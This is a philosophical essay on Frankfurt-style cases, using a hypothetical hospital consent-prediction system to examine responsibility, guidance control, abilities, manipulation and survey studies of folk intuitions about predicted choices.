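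Derk Pereboom changes what the intervener looks for. Joe is deciding whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a moral reason occurred to him with a certain force, and even then he might still claim the deduction. Nothing determines whether the reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would detect such a reason and make Joe choose to evade the tax. No such reason occurs to him, and he evades the tax on his own.

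This device monitors only for something that has to happen before Joe could decide not to evade the tax, and that could happen at any time until he decides. It doesn't need a sign that he *will* evade it. A standby intervener could work the same way if Ana would refuse only after worrying strongly enough about her privacy. She did think about her privacy, but she wasn't alarmed enough to trigger the system.

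Joe's remaining alternative was to have a moral thought that would have triggered the device. Pereboom's supporters say this alternative isn't robust, because it would be unreasonable to hold Joe responsible on the ground that he didn't have that thought. Lockie disagrees about a similar case of Widerker's, in which Jones has promised to visit his uncle before a critical operation but spends the afternoon with an old girlfriend instead. Unknown to Jones, a brain malfunction has removed something he would have needed to decide on the visit. Lockie argues that Jones could still have started towards the right decision, and that nobody would have blamed him if the malfunction had then stopped him.

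That seems a good answer if Jones can choose to think harder about his promise. It is less convincing if people can't choose whether the crucial thought comes to them. Widerker now accepts that a version of Frankfurt's argument works, although he helped develop the dilemma and remains a libertarian.

### Can the case work if determinism is true?

Fischer accepts the other half of the dilemma, in which the sign guarantees Jones's choice. In his example, Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. Furrowing his left brow determines that Jones will choose Obama. If he furrowed his right brow instead, the chip would make him choose Obama anyway.

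Fischer argues only that if Jones isn't responsible, his lack of alternatives is not the reason. Determinism and Black's device together ensure that Jones can't choose otherwise, whether or not determinism would be enough by itself. But the device never intervenes, so Fischer thinks its role in removing Jones's alternatives can't affect his responsibility. He concludes that if determinism takes responsibility away, it must do so in some way other than by removing alternatives.

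Widerker and Goetz (2012), in *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense*, object that Fischer has shown only what Jones *will* do. The furrowed brow and the laws of nature imply that Jones will choose Obama, and Black can be sure of it. It doesn't follow that Jones was unable to begin choosing McCain, unless determinism by itself removes that ability, a question Fischer wanted to leave open. Evodius's argument about foreknowledge fails because it makes the same inference from "he will" to "he must."

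Cohen, in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, grants Fischer that determinism and Black together imply that Jones can't choose otherwise. But this doesn't show that Black's device helps explain why he can't. Suppose that determinism alone removes Jones's alternatives, and that Lisa is giving a lecture across town. Determinism and Lisa's lecture together also imply that Jones can't choose otherwise. The lecture is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility, but nobody would infer that his lack of alternatives is irrelevant too. Fischer needs Black's device to be part of the explanation, and Cohen argues that Fischer can't assume it is when arguing against incompatibilists.

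David Palmer argues against the idea that a fact can affect someone's responsibility for an act only if it helped cause the act. Suppose a man has an irresistible desire to break a promise and tries as hard as he can to resist. His effort doesn't explain his decision, because he would have made the same decision without it. Yet the effort seems to be part of why he isn't to blame. Cohen rejects this as a counterexample. If Palmer is right, though, Frankfurt's original argument is also weakened, because it infers that Black's presence doesn't excuse Jones from the fact that it doesn't explain what Jones did. Even so, Black's device, unlike the man's effort, reveals nothing about the person whose responsibility is in question.

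### Two meanings of "undetermined"

Kane says that if Jones's choice is undetermined up to the moment when it occurs, Black cannot know what it will be until it is too late. Cain (2014), in *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples*, points out that this could mean either of two things:

- At no single earlier moment do things already settle what Jones will choose.
- Even the whole history of earlier moments, taken together, doesn't settle what he will choose.

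Cain illustrates the difference with an atom that moves at random but can't jump. At any moment before noon, the atom could still end up anywhere at noon, because its speed has no limit. But its complete path before noon settles where it will be at noon, since it has to arrive at the point the path is approaching.

Suppose a controller wants an atom to be at a point P at noon but would rather not move it. He requires it to be within a tenth of a metre of P when less than a tenth of a second is left, within a hundredth of a metre when less than a hundredth of a second is left, and so on without end. If the atom strays too far, he still has time to move it. If it never does, it reaches P by its own random movement. The controller has guaranteed the result, although it was not settled at any earlier moment.

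Kane's argument therefore fails if "undetermined" has the first meaning. If it has the second, Cain thinks Kane is asking too much, since even this wildly random atom would count as determined. A libertarian could reply that a free choice must be undetermined in the second sense, open given everything that happened before it. It is also unclear whether people approach decisions as an atom approaches a point. Cain's example shows that one argument is invalid, but he doesn't offer a human case. He considers Frankfurt's examples highly problematic for other reasons.

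The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus about the principle after half a century of debate. It is unclear whether a perfect standby intervener is possible without determinism. If it is, the principle implies that Ana isn't responsible for saying yes because of a device that did nothing. It seems more plausible that the principle is false.

### A computer that predicts a movement

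Any real intervener has to rely on probabilistic signs and act on them in time. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested how late people can cancel a movement that a computer is already predicting.

The computer looked for the readiness potential, a slow change in electrical activity over the brain's movement areas that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. Ten participants each had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point if they pressed the button while the light was green and lost a point if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers then used the brain recordings to train the computer to turn the light red when it detected that the person was about to move.

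*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that participants pressed on green in about two thirds of the trials when the light changed at random, but in only about a third when the computer was predicting them. In about 20% of the prediction trials, they pressed the button even though the light had turned red. In about 15%, they started to move but stopped before pressing. The rest of the time they didn't visibly move, so either they had cancelled very early or the computer had raised a false alarm. A separate brain signal suggested that at least some of these were real cancellations.

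People rarely moved if the light had changed more than 200 milliseconds before their muscles would have become active. The readiness potential began more than 1,000 milliseconds before that moment, so for at least 800 milliseconds they could still cancel a movement their brain was already preparing. After that they couldn't help starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before they reached the button. Matsuhashi and Hallett, using another method that *Probing for Intentions* describes, put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the action. This point probably also varies from one movement to the next, and the Berlin team says it may be impossible to tell on a single occasion whether it has passed.

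The computer rarely had the whole window in which to intervene. In 40% of the later trials it recorded its prediction without changing the light, and most of these silent predictions came around when the movement began. This suggests that the sign is easiest to recognise when the least time remains to act on it. Black's problem of waiting too long is therefore also a practical one, whether or not determinism is true.

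The readiness potential in the experiment is also a real example of a sign that doesn't guarantee what follows, since people could stop after it had begun. However, they stopped in response to a red light, which doesn't show that they would have changed their minds without it. As Why Evolution Is True's *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (2016) points out, cancelling a movement is a decision too, and brain scans might be able to predict it. So the experiment can't show whether anything determined the participants' choices.

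It tells us even less about choices like Ana's. *Free Will and Neuroscience* notes that the computer predicted whether and when people would press a button, not *what* they would choose. They also had little reason to prefer one moment to another. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports later experiments that seem to show no readiness potential before more deliberate choices. A hospital system would probably have to judge from Ana's past answers instead, which are a less certain guide than Black's twitch.

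### An intervener that is right nine times in ten

Suppose the hospital asks 1,000 patients, of whom 700 are about to agree and 300 are about to refuse. The system predicts correctly for 90% of each group. It redirects everyone it predicts will refuse, and the redirection always works.

| | About to agree (700) | About to refuse (300) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system leaves them alone | 630 agree | 30 refuse | 660 |
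| The system redirects them | 70 agree | 270 agree | 340 |

The hospital gets 970 agreements instead of 700. Only 630 of them come from people who agree unaided, and 30 people still refuse because the system wrongly predicted that they would agree.

Suppose Ana is one of the 630. If she had been going to refuse, the system would have had a 10% chance of missing it. She therefore had an alternative, if having one only means that she might have refused. But she had no control over whether the system made a mistake. Similarly, if a guard forgets to lock a prisoner's door one night in ten, the prisoner may get out, but we would hardly say that he can leave whenever he likes.

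The chance of refusing would fall to 1% if the system were right 99% of the time, and to nothing if it were always right. Someone who thinks Ana's responsibility depends on her alternatives has to say that it fades as the system improves or disappears once the system is always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that abilities come in degrees and that responsibility might as well. But Ana would have the same thoughts and press the same button in each case, so it is hard to believe that she becomes less responsible whenever an engineer improves the software. Frankfurt's view that responsibility doesn't require alternatives fits these cases better.

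His argument doesn't cover the 70 people whom the system redirected even though they were about to agree, because Black never interferes with Jones. They are more like another Jones in Frankfurt's paper, who decides to do something and then hears a threat that frightens him so badly that he forgets his decision and acts only from fear. Frankfurt says that this man may be responsible for making the decision, but not for the act. Similarly, the 70 would have agreed without the system, but the system caused the agreement they actually gave.

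A more accurate system would interfere with fewer of these people. At 99% accuracy, 693 people would agree unaided, and the system would redirect only seven others who were about to agree. But only three people would succeed in refusing. Better prediction therefore lets more people reach their answers by themselves, while reducing the chance that anyone who wants to refuse can do so.

The system also makes a yes almost useless as evidence of what the person was going to say. The chance that a given patient was going to agree is 70% before she answers, and a yes raises it only to 700 out of 970, or about 72%. The chance that she agreed without intervention is 630 out of 970, or about 65%. A no is much more informative, since everyone who refuses was going to refuse.

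Counting the answers doesn't help much either. If *w* patients are about to agree, the number of agreements is *w* + 0.9 × (1,000 − *w*), or 900 + 0.1*w*. So the hospital would get 900 agreements even if every patient had been about to refuse.

A log of the system's interventions would be far more informative. If it shows that the system left Ana alone, she agreed without its intervention. Of the 340 people the system redirected, 70 would have agreed anyway, but the log can't be used to identify them because the system predicted that all 340 would refuse.

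## Does a predictable choice still respond to the person's own reasons?

A log can show that the system left Ana alone, but not how she arrived at her answer. Ben, another patient, has been in the waiting room for six hours. He presses "yes" because that button is highlighted, and would have done so on almost any form. The system could predict both answers and leave both patients alone. If freedom doesn't require alternatives, the difference between Ana and Ben must lie in how each came to say yes. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have an influential account of that difference.

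### Two cars that turn right

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, introduces the account with two cars. The driver of the first turns right and could have turned left. The second car has a steering fault that its driver doesn't know about, and it would veer right if she tried to go any other way. But she wants to go right, so the fault never takes effect. Fischer says both drivers have *guidance control*, because each steers the car to the right rather than just making it swerve by sneezing. Only the first driver also has *regulative control*, the power to steer the car somewhere else. He thinks responsibility requires only guidance control.

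Fischer calls his position semicompatibilism. It holds that people can be responsible in a deterministic world even if determinism takes away their alternatives. On this view, our responsibility doesn't depend on whether physicists find laws that hold with 99% or 100% probability. Fischer likes that it doesn't "hang on a thread" in this way, but he admits that this is a reason to want such a theory, not evidence that it is true.

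Fischer also asks why guidance control would be worth having, given that the person may make no difference to what happens. He suggests its value is that she makes a kind of statement, as an artist does. Ana said yes on her own, even though the standby intervener would otherwise have obtained a yes from her. A patient who wanted some say over where her records go may not be satisfied with that.

### What the account asks of Ana

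On Fischer and Ravizza's definition, a person has guidance control of an act if and only if it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" just means the way the act came about, such as ordinary reasoning, an irresistible urge or direct stimulation of the brain. To find out whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we imagine situations in which it still operates but the person has sufficient reason to do something else. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out the two requirements:

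- **Regular receptivity:** she recognises such reasons, including some moral ones, across a range of these situations, and the cases in which she does form an understandable pattern.
- **Weak reactivity:** in at least one of these situations, she recognises the reason and acts differently because of it.

Todd and Tognazzini give the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She should be able to see that $5 million would be too much. If she could recognize $5 million as too much but not $6 million, her pattern of recognition would make no sense, and she would fail the test.

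The second requirement is much weaker because Fischer and Ravizza believe that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Alfred Mele doubts this. In his example, Fred is so afraid of leaving home that he has stayed indoors for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he seems to meet the requirement. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home, because his fear is strong but not irresistible. They add that being responsible doesn't make him blameworthy.

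Ben probably has guidance control too. Even tired, he would have stopped at a form that asked for one of his kidneys. Guidance control therefore distinguishes people from puppets, but not careful choices from careless ones. To judge how well Ana considered the request, we have to ask how strong a reason it would have taken to change her answer.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza describe Mary, a firm supporter of abortion rights until a surgeon secretly implants the opposite values. Her new values respond to reasons, but they don't think she is responsible for acting on them until she has taken responsibility for the new mechanism. People normally do this as they grow up. Fischer (2006) writes in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that they come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others can fairly react to what they do. They don't need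 to know where all their thoughts came from. Ana can therefore own her reasoning without knowing that anyone has predicted its result.

Ana passes the test with the forecaster for the same reasons as with the witness. If the form had said that the researchers would give her records to an insurer, she would have seen this as a reason to refuse, and refused. The able bystander would have let her. The standby intervener would have stopped her, but Fischer and Ravizza test only the process that actually produced her choice. That process was her own reasoning, and an intervention would have replaced it with something else. Fischer explains that imaginary situations matter only because they help describe the actual process, so Ana doesn't need to be able to bring them about. On this account she is equally free in all four versions.

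The argument is clearest if the intervener would have stimulated her brain. If it would instead have lied to her about delays to her treatment, she would still have reasoned in the ordinary way, but from a false premise. Fischer and Ravizza then have to treat reasoning from a planted lie as a different mechanism from reasoning without one. That seems sensible, but it means that a mechanism is defined partly by where a person's information comes from.

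Todd and Tognazzini raise a different problem. Their character Tony can see that hurting other people is a reason not to slap them, but he inexplicably can't see this about one person, whom he slaps. His mechanism is generally receptive to reasons, so he seems to pass the test, yet it is hard to blame him for ignoring a reason he was unable to recognise. A patient could similarly weigh costs and risks sensibly but be unable to see her own privacy as a reason to refuse a doctor. Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that a person be able to recognise the reasons that actually apply to her. Ana would meet this stricter condition, since she did think about her privacy.

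### Forecasts from reasons and forecasts from weaknesses

A successful forecast can be evidence that someone responds to reasons. Ana's old friend predicts that she will say yes by thinking about her father's illness and how much her privacy matters to her. The forecast comes true because Ana follows those reasons, and if she tended to ignore them, the friend would be right only by luck. The system might predict just as reliably that Ben will say yes from how long he has waited and how the screen is designed, but that forecast works because he isn't paying attention to his reasons.

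One correct forecast doesn't show whether it was based on the person's own reasons. Two systems could correctly forecast the same patient's choice, one by using what she cares about and the other by assuming that tired people press whichever button is highlighted.

| What the patient sees | Forecast from her reasons | Forecast from tiredness |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital researchers want her records; "yes" is highlighted | Yes | Yes |
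| The researchers will also pass the records to her insurer; "yes" is highlighted | No | Yes |
| Hospital researchers want her records; "no" is highlighted | Yes | No |

The systems give the same answers on the original form, but different answers when somebody adds a good reason to refuse or changes the highlighting, which isn't a reason. The patient is responding to reasons if her answers match the middle column, but not if they match the right-hand column, or at least not to reasons of this size.

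A test should check the patient's answers as well as the forecasts. An engineer could add the insurer to the form and find that the system still gives Ana a 95% chance of saying yes. That could mean Ana wouldn't notice the change, or that the system doesn't use the form in its prediction. Centaur kept giving the old answers after researchers rewrote the questions, but this isn't evidence that people can't follow new instructions.

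The hospital can't run this test on Ana alone, because her answer to one version would influence her answer to the next, but it could compare groups. Suppose it has two real studies, identical except that one shares records with insurers, and it randomly chooses which one to offer each patient. If 90% agree to the ordinary study and 40% to the other, about half of the patients or more would change their answer because records are shared with insurers. If the figures are 90% and 88%, the hospital has good reason to worry about how it is asking.

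A habitual choice may or may not respond to the person's reasons. Ana might agree to every request from medical researchers because she thought the matter through years ago, and a system could predict her choice from her record alone. If she would still stop to reconsider when a request mentioned an insurer, her habit responds to reasons well enough. The system could have the same record of yeses for a patient who has learned to click through every form without reading it.

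As with the addicted gambler, the forecast doesn't cause the weakness it relies on.

### Levy's unused helper

Fischer and Ravizza can set the standby intervener aside because it isn't part of Ana's mechanism. In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy argues that this dismisses the intervener too quickly, because a person's capabilities can depend on devices that never do anything. His argument uses what he calls a Frankfurt enabler, an intervener who would *help* someone to act if a signal called for it.

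Cova (2014), in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, describes one of Levy's examples. Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a phobia of deep water that is stronger than she realises. Without help, she would panic and fail if she tried to rescue the child. But a kindly neurosurgeon has implanted a chip in her brain without her knowledge, and would use it to calm her if she decided to try. She doesn't try, and the child drowns.

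Jillian seems responsible for the child's death, because she would have saved him if she had tried. Without the chip, she would still deserve blame for not trying, but not for the death. Since the chip never did anything, Levy infers that its presence alone gave her a capacity that matters to responsibility. If an unused device can give someone such a capacity, we can't assume that Black's unused device leaves a person's capacities intact. Levy thinks people who assume this have a mistaken view of the mind, in which a person's capacities depend only on what is inside her.

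Cova first replies that the chip may change what Jillian failed to do, not what she was capable of. She failed to save the child if she had the chip, but only failed to try if she didn't, since trying wouldn't have worked without it. What a person failed to do depends on what they could have achieved, but acts such as voting for a candidate usually depend only on what actually happened. Jones acted, so Black's device doesn't change what he did.

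This reply also applies to Ana, because she pressed a button. But suppose the hospital treated silence as agreement. Her "yes" would then be a failure to object, and so a failure to act, like Jillian's. If the system would have blocked any objection, Ana failed to try to stop the researchers from getting her file, but she didn't fail to stop them. On Cova's own reasoning, an intervener that never acts could make more difference to a patient who stays silent than to one who answers.

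Cova also argues that even if Levy were right about capacities, that wouldn't save the principle of alternative possibilities. Levy attacks Frankfurt's comparison of Jones with and without Black, but Cova thinks we can skip the comparison because Jones seems responsible as soon as we hear the story. If Black's device took away some ability, responsibility evidently doesn't require that ability.

To test this, Cova gave 200 people a story about a security guard who decides to steal a car. A device in his brain would have made him decide to steal it if he hadn't decided to on his own. Of the 179 people who agreed that he couldn't have done otherwise, 163 (91%) held him morally responsible. Only 82 of the 179 said they had compared the story with one in which nobody was waiting to intervene. Of those 82, 94% held the guard responsible, compared with 89% of the others, a difference that could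 easily be due to chance.

People don't always know how they reached a judgement, so the survey isn't conclusive, but it makes it less likely that they call the guard responsible only because they assume that unused devices change nothing. Levy also argues that our intuitions are inconsistent, because we accept that an unused intervener can give someone a capacity but not that it can take one away, as Cova and Naar report in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?* Cova offers a counterexample. If an evil neuroscientist would have *given* Jillian a terror of water as soon as she tried to help, we don't hold her responsible for the death, although we still blame her for not trying.

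Cova's argument is about responsibility. Even if it succeeds, the standby intervener may have deprived Ana of something else she had reason to want.

### Does the intervener remove the capacity to refuse or only mask it?

A cup can stay fragile even if a spell ensures it will never break. Philosophers say that the spell masks the cup's fragility. Some philosophers, called the new dispositionalists in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017), think abilities work in a similar way. On their view, being able to do something means being disposed to do it when one tries. Kadri Vihvelin uses this idea to argue that Jones keeps the ability to do otherwise while Black is watching him.

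Vihvelin also distinguishes interveners by when they would act, as Holton explains in his lecture notes. Some wait until the person starts to form the unwanted intention, which is too late to rule out every alternative. Others, like Black, rely on an earlier sign. The standby intervener is of this second kind and is the harder case for anyone who says that Ana could have refused.

We can tell a masked capacity from a missing one by asking what would happen if someone switched the system off. Ana could then refuse without having to learn or recover anything, so she had the capacity all along. If her upbringing had left her unable to question a doctor, switching off the system wouldn't enable her to refuse. The same would be true if the system had already altered her brain to stop her from ever thinking of refusal, but then it would have intervened rather than staying on standby.

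Jillian's chip is a problem for this view. Cohen (2016), in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, argues that Vihvelin's position is incompatible with cases in which an intervener much like Black gives somebody an ability. If switching off a device can take away Jillian's ability to save the child, switching one on might take away Ana's ability to refuse. *Abilities to do otherwise* argues that an ability is always an ability to do something in certain circumstances, and that this undermines Vihvelin's account. Ana might then be able to refuse only when nobody is ready to stop her.

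David Lewis left another account of ability in an outline found among his papers after his death. According to Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, he held that a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to it, meaning no "robust preventer". A system that would have stopped Ana however she went about refusing seems to be a robust preventer, so on this account she probably wasn't able to refuse.

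These philosophers disagree about which facts the word "able" describes, though they could agree about everything that happened in Ana's head and what the system would have done. A masked capacity is enough for Fischer and Ravizza because they want to know how Ana was reasoning, but it isn't enough for a patient who wants to keep her records private.

### Freedom without might-have-beens

Carolina Sartorio thinks we don't need to discuss abilities to explain why the standby intervener doesn't matter. In an interview with Marshall, *An Actual Sequence View of Freedom*, she argues that how free an act is depends only on its actual causes, so two acts with the same causes are equally free. A demon who watches someone but never intervenes isn't a cause of anything she does, so he can't make her less free. Sartorio thinks Fischer and Ravizza overlook this when they define responsiveness by what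 would happen in imaginary situations.

Sartorio argues that actual causes alone can show that Ana was sensitive to reasons she didn't have, because the *absence* of a reason can be a cause. Someone with an irresistible compulsion to eat apples eats one almost entirely because of the compulsion. Someone who freely eats an apple does so partly because she doesn't believe that it will make her ill, or that another person badly needs it, even if neither thought crosses her mind. Franklin (2016), in *Causation and Free Will*, reports the definition this way: a person is sensitive to reasons when she acts because of the absence of sufficient reasons to refrain, for a suitably wide range of such reasons.

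Ana said yes partly because no insurer was involved and she had no evidence that the researchers were careless with data. Ben's yes has a shorter explanation. Sartorio's view therefore distinguishes Ana from Ben but treats the forecaster, the able bystander and the standby intervener alike.

The standby intervener still causes a difficulty. If an insurer had been involved, the system would have made Ana say yes, so we can't show that the insurer's absence was part of why she agreed by saying that she would otherwise have refused. *Causation and the Grounds of Freedom* (2018) questions whether Sartorio's account of sensitivity is consistent with Frankfurt cases, which motivate her view. Sartorio can reply that something may be a cause even if its effect would have happened without it. But she then needs another way to show that the insurer's absence was a cause, and Franklin finds her unclear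 about what makes absences causes.

Fischer and Ravizza have an easier answer, because they can leave the system out and ask how Ana's own reasoning would have gone. Sartorio wanted to avoid relying on such imaginary situations, but it may be hard to explain what sensitivity to reasons is without them.

### A predictor that chooses what Ana reads

In all five versions of Ana's story, the system does not change the description of the research. Suppose a system far better than any that exists has a thousand accurate descriptions of the programme and can predict her answer to each. She would refuse after reading any of 990 of them. The system shows her one of the other ten, which begins with her father's illness and leaves out where the records will go.

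It is surprisingly hard to find anything wrong with Ana's choice using these accounts. She reasons in her usual way. She would have refused if the page had mentioned an insurer, so her reasoning is responsive, and nothing masks her capacity to say no. Fischer and Ravizza hold that ordinary reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose crucial inputs someone has implanted through direct manipulation. But Ana read a page of true sentences, which is not obviously an implant, and Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of what makes one mechanism different from another.

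On Sartorio's view, the system now matters because it is one of the causes of Ana's yes. But that doesn't make her unfree. Sartorio discusses a manipulation argument like the one about Diana, in which a demon arranges some facts around the time of a person's birth so that the person later commits a crime. She thinks the person is responsible for the crime, and that the demon's obvious guilt distracts us from this. If lightning had produced the same facts, we would be much less inclined to excuse the person.

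The comparison with lightning leaves out that the system picks its page to fit Ana. If chance had picked the page, she would almost certainly have refused, because only one page in a hundred would have persuaded her. If she had cared less about her father and more about money, the system would have found a page about the savings to the health service. So her answer would have stayed the same through many changes in what she cared about, even though she would have been reasoning normally each time.

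We could deal with this by counting the system's choice of page as part of the mechanism that produced Ana's answer, and then asking whether the whole process would have responded to a good reason to refuse. If the hospital had planned to give her records to an insurer, the system would have chosen a page that didn't mention it, and she would have said yes. So the process as a whole doesn't respond to reasons, even though Ana's part of it does. A mechanism that included the standby intervener would fail the same test, but we can leave the intervener out for Sartorio's reason, which is that it contributed nothing to Ana's answer. The choice of page did contribute, so we can't leave it out for that reason.

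This would make Fischer and Ravizza's account more demanding, and the added demands would be hard to limit, because nearly everyone who asks for something chooses their words with the likely answer in mind. A doctor who knows that Ana is anxious may also begin with her father. But if the records were going to an insurer, a good doctor would tell her.

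## Do ordinary people think that prediction takes away free will?

Many arguments about free will depend on how a story strikes the reader. Frankfurt's argument, for example, requires readers to agree that Jones is responsible even though Black was ready to step in. Philosophers on both sides have claimed that common sense supports them. *Surveying Freedom* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2005) quotes Robert Kane, who thinks most people are incompatibilists until philosophers talk them out of it, and Daniel Dennett, who thinks ordinary people don't care whether someone could have done otherwise when they hold him responsible. Nahmias and colleagues surveyed people who hadn't studied the problem, which nobody had done systematically before.

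### A computer that foresees a robbery

The researchers avoided the word "determinism" because their first surveys showed that many people take it to mean the opposite of free will. Instead, they told undergraduates a story about a supercomputer that can deduce everything that will happen from the laws of nature and the current state of the world. In 2150, it deduces that Jeremy Hall, who will be born 20 years later, will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195. He robs the bank at that time.

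Most of the students thought such a computer was impossible. The researchers asked them to imagine that it existed anyway, and that Jeremy didn't know about the prediction. In response, 76% said that he robbed the bank of his own free will. To test whether they said this only because they wanted to blame a robber, the researchers told other students that the computer had foreseen Jeremy saving a child from a burning building, or going jogging. He saved the child of his own free will according to 68%, and went jogging of his own free will according to 79%. In separate groups, 83% thought he deserved blame for the robbery and 88% thought he deserved praise for the rescue.

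The students disagreed more about whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise. Most (67%) said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but most said he could *not* have chosen to leave the child (62%) or to skip his jog (57%).

Nahmias and colleagues suggest that some people may agree with Frankfurt that an act can be free without alternatives. Each student answered only one of these questions, so the survey doesn't directly show that anybody held both views. But if the groups were alike, so that 88% of people would praise Jeremy for the rescue and 62% would say he couldn't have chosen otherwise, then at least 50% would say both (88 + 62 − 100). By the same reasoning, at least 30% would say that he saved the child of his own free will but couldn't have chosen otherwise.

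The supercomputer has no power over Jeremy in this story, so it resembles Ana's forecaster, except that it is always right and makes its forecast 45 years ahead.

### A brain scanner that can also interfere

Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) replaced the supercomputer with a brain scanner in a later series of experiments, reported in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*. In their scenario, a woman called Jill agrees to wear the scanner, a lightweight cap, for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict every decision she makes, with 100% accuracy, before she is aware of having decided. She sometimes tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. On election day, they predict her votes for President and Governor.

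In one version the scientists can't alter Jill's brain activity, while in another they can do so without her noticing, and they change one of her votes. Most participants thought that prediction left Jill's free will intact unless the scientists could also manipulate her. The results were similar when the story put more emphasis on the mind being physical, and when it suggested that the mind isn't physical by replacing the neuroscientists with mind readers.

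Nahmias and Thompson report more detailed figures in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*. They gave students almost the same stories and analysed 122 responses to the version with prediction only. The version with interference had 166 participants.

| What the scientists could do and did | Did Jill have free will? | Was she responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| They could only predict her vote | 91% said yes | 90.2% said yes |
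| They could change her votes, but left this one alone | 74.3% said yes | 83.2% said yes |
| They changed this vote | 80.2% said no | 74.3% said no |

The cases in the first two rows are the closest to the question about Ana. In both, the scientists foresaw Jill's vote and did nothing to it, but only in the second could they have changed it. That makes them like the able bystander in the second row and like the forecaster, who couldn't have changed Ana's answer, in the first. Voting is also a little like consenting, in that it matters partly because the decision is supposed to be the person's own.

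When someone had the power to interfere, the share of people who said that Jill had free will was about 17 points lower, even for a vote that nobody interfered with. The share who held her responsible was 7 points lower. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that the first difference is too large to be due to chance, but the second could be.

The 17-point difference should be interpreted cautiously, because the people in the second group had also read that the scientists changed Jill's *other* vote. Some may have doubted that the scientists had left this one alone, or may have disliked them enough to rate everything lower. Only one version gave the scientists this power, so the study also can't separate the effect of scientists who could intervene but never would from that of scientists who would have intervened if Jill had voted differently. A better test would change none of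 Jill's votes. One group would read that the scientists could change a vote but never would, and another that they would have changed any vote against their favourite candidate.

Cova's survey about the security guard did use a device that never acts, and most people still held the guard responsible. But Cova asked about responsibility for a theft, and Jill's results suggest that people may doubt someone's freedom more readily than her responsibility.

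### Why prediction and interference seem so different

Nahmias and Thompson think that people deny responsibility when they believe something other than a person's own reasons fully caused what she did. They call this the causal competition principle. When the scientists could only predict Jill's vote, 21.4% of participants agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did, and people who agreed with statements like this were more likely to deny free will and responsibility. When the scientists changed her vote, 59.4% said her reasons played no role.

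On this explanation, most people assumed the scanner was detecting Jill's reasons, so it would be predicting her much as Ana's old friend predicts Ana, but with better information. People would presumably be more worried by a system that predicted Ana from how tired she was, although the experiments didn't test this.

The principle explains why people thought a changed vote was unfree, but it doesn't easily explain why there were doubts about whether the vote was free when the scientists left it alone, since Jill's own reasons produced that vote. Perhaps some participants thought that being in someone's power makes a person less free, even if the power isn't used.

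In *Your Brain as the Source of Free Will Worth Wanting*, Nahmias offers a theory of why manipulation differs from ordinary causation. To find the source of a decision, we look for the cause whose connection with it is most stable when other things change. If Romeo wants to kiss Juliet, he will reach her even if a wall is in his way, so his desire is a better candidate for the source than the route he took. A manipulator with enough knowledge and power can get the decision she wants under many different conditions, so her intention is the source. In a deterministic world without a manipulator, no single event in the distant past has such a stable connection with what a person decides.

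The standby intervener is a difficult case for this theory. Ana would have said yes whether she cared more about her father or her privacy, because the system was set to get a yes either way. If we go only by stability, the system's setting is a better candidate for the source of her answer than her own reasons are, even though the system never did anything. Nahmias could reply that only something that actually caused the answer can be its source. That seems right, but then we can use stability only to choose between actual causes, not to decide whether an unused power matters.

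### Did people accept that the prediction was perfect?

A participant who says that Jill is free may not have accepted that the scientists can't be wrong. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017) argue in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics* that many participants read their own view of choice into the story. They compare this with an experiment in which people heard a story about God answering two prayers. Many remembered God finishing one before starting the other, though the story hadn't said so and the same people agreed that God can do two things at once.

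Rose and colleagues distinguish *importing*, which adds something the story leaves open, from *intruding*, which adds something that contradicts it. If people believe that human choices are undetermined, they might imagine that Jill can still vote differently after the scanner has shown how she will vote. We would then learn nothing from their answers about whether a perfectly predictable person can be free.

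In the first of six experiments, Rose and colleagues gave the 2014 stories to Americans online and analysed 102 responses. When the scientists only predicted Jill's vote, 94% said that she chose freely. When they changed it, nobody did. The researchers then looked at the people who had called the predicted vote free:

- 69% said she could have voted for somebody else after the brain activity that predicted her vote.
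- 81% said she could have done so when she became aware of how she was going to vote.
- 84% said she could have changed her mind at that point.

Sixty percent of these people gave all three answers. Rose and colleagues conclude that this group had misunderstood the story, since a perfect prediction left Jill no such possibility.

Answers to the last two questions are weaker evidence than they seem. In the story, Jill does sometimes change her mind at the last second, and the scientists foresee it. So someone could reasonably say both that she was able to change her mind and that the scientists would have known if she was going to.

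The question about what Jill could do after the brain activity is a better test, but it gave a different result in the third experiment, which used a simpler story. Jill only had to press a button with her left or right hand, and the scientists predicted she would use her left. Of the people who read about prediction, 97% said she chose freely. Only 24% of those people said she could have used her right hand after the brain activity occurred, about the same as among people who read about manipulation and said she wasn't free. So roughly three quarters of the people who called Jill free didn't make the most direct mistake. Rose and colleagues point out that many still made the other mistakes, with 51% saying she could have switched hands when she became aware of her decision and 62% saying she could have changed her mind.

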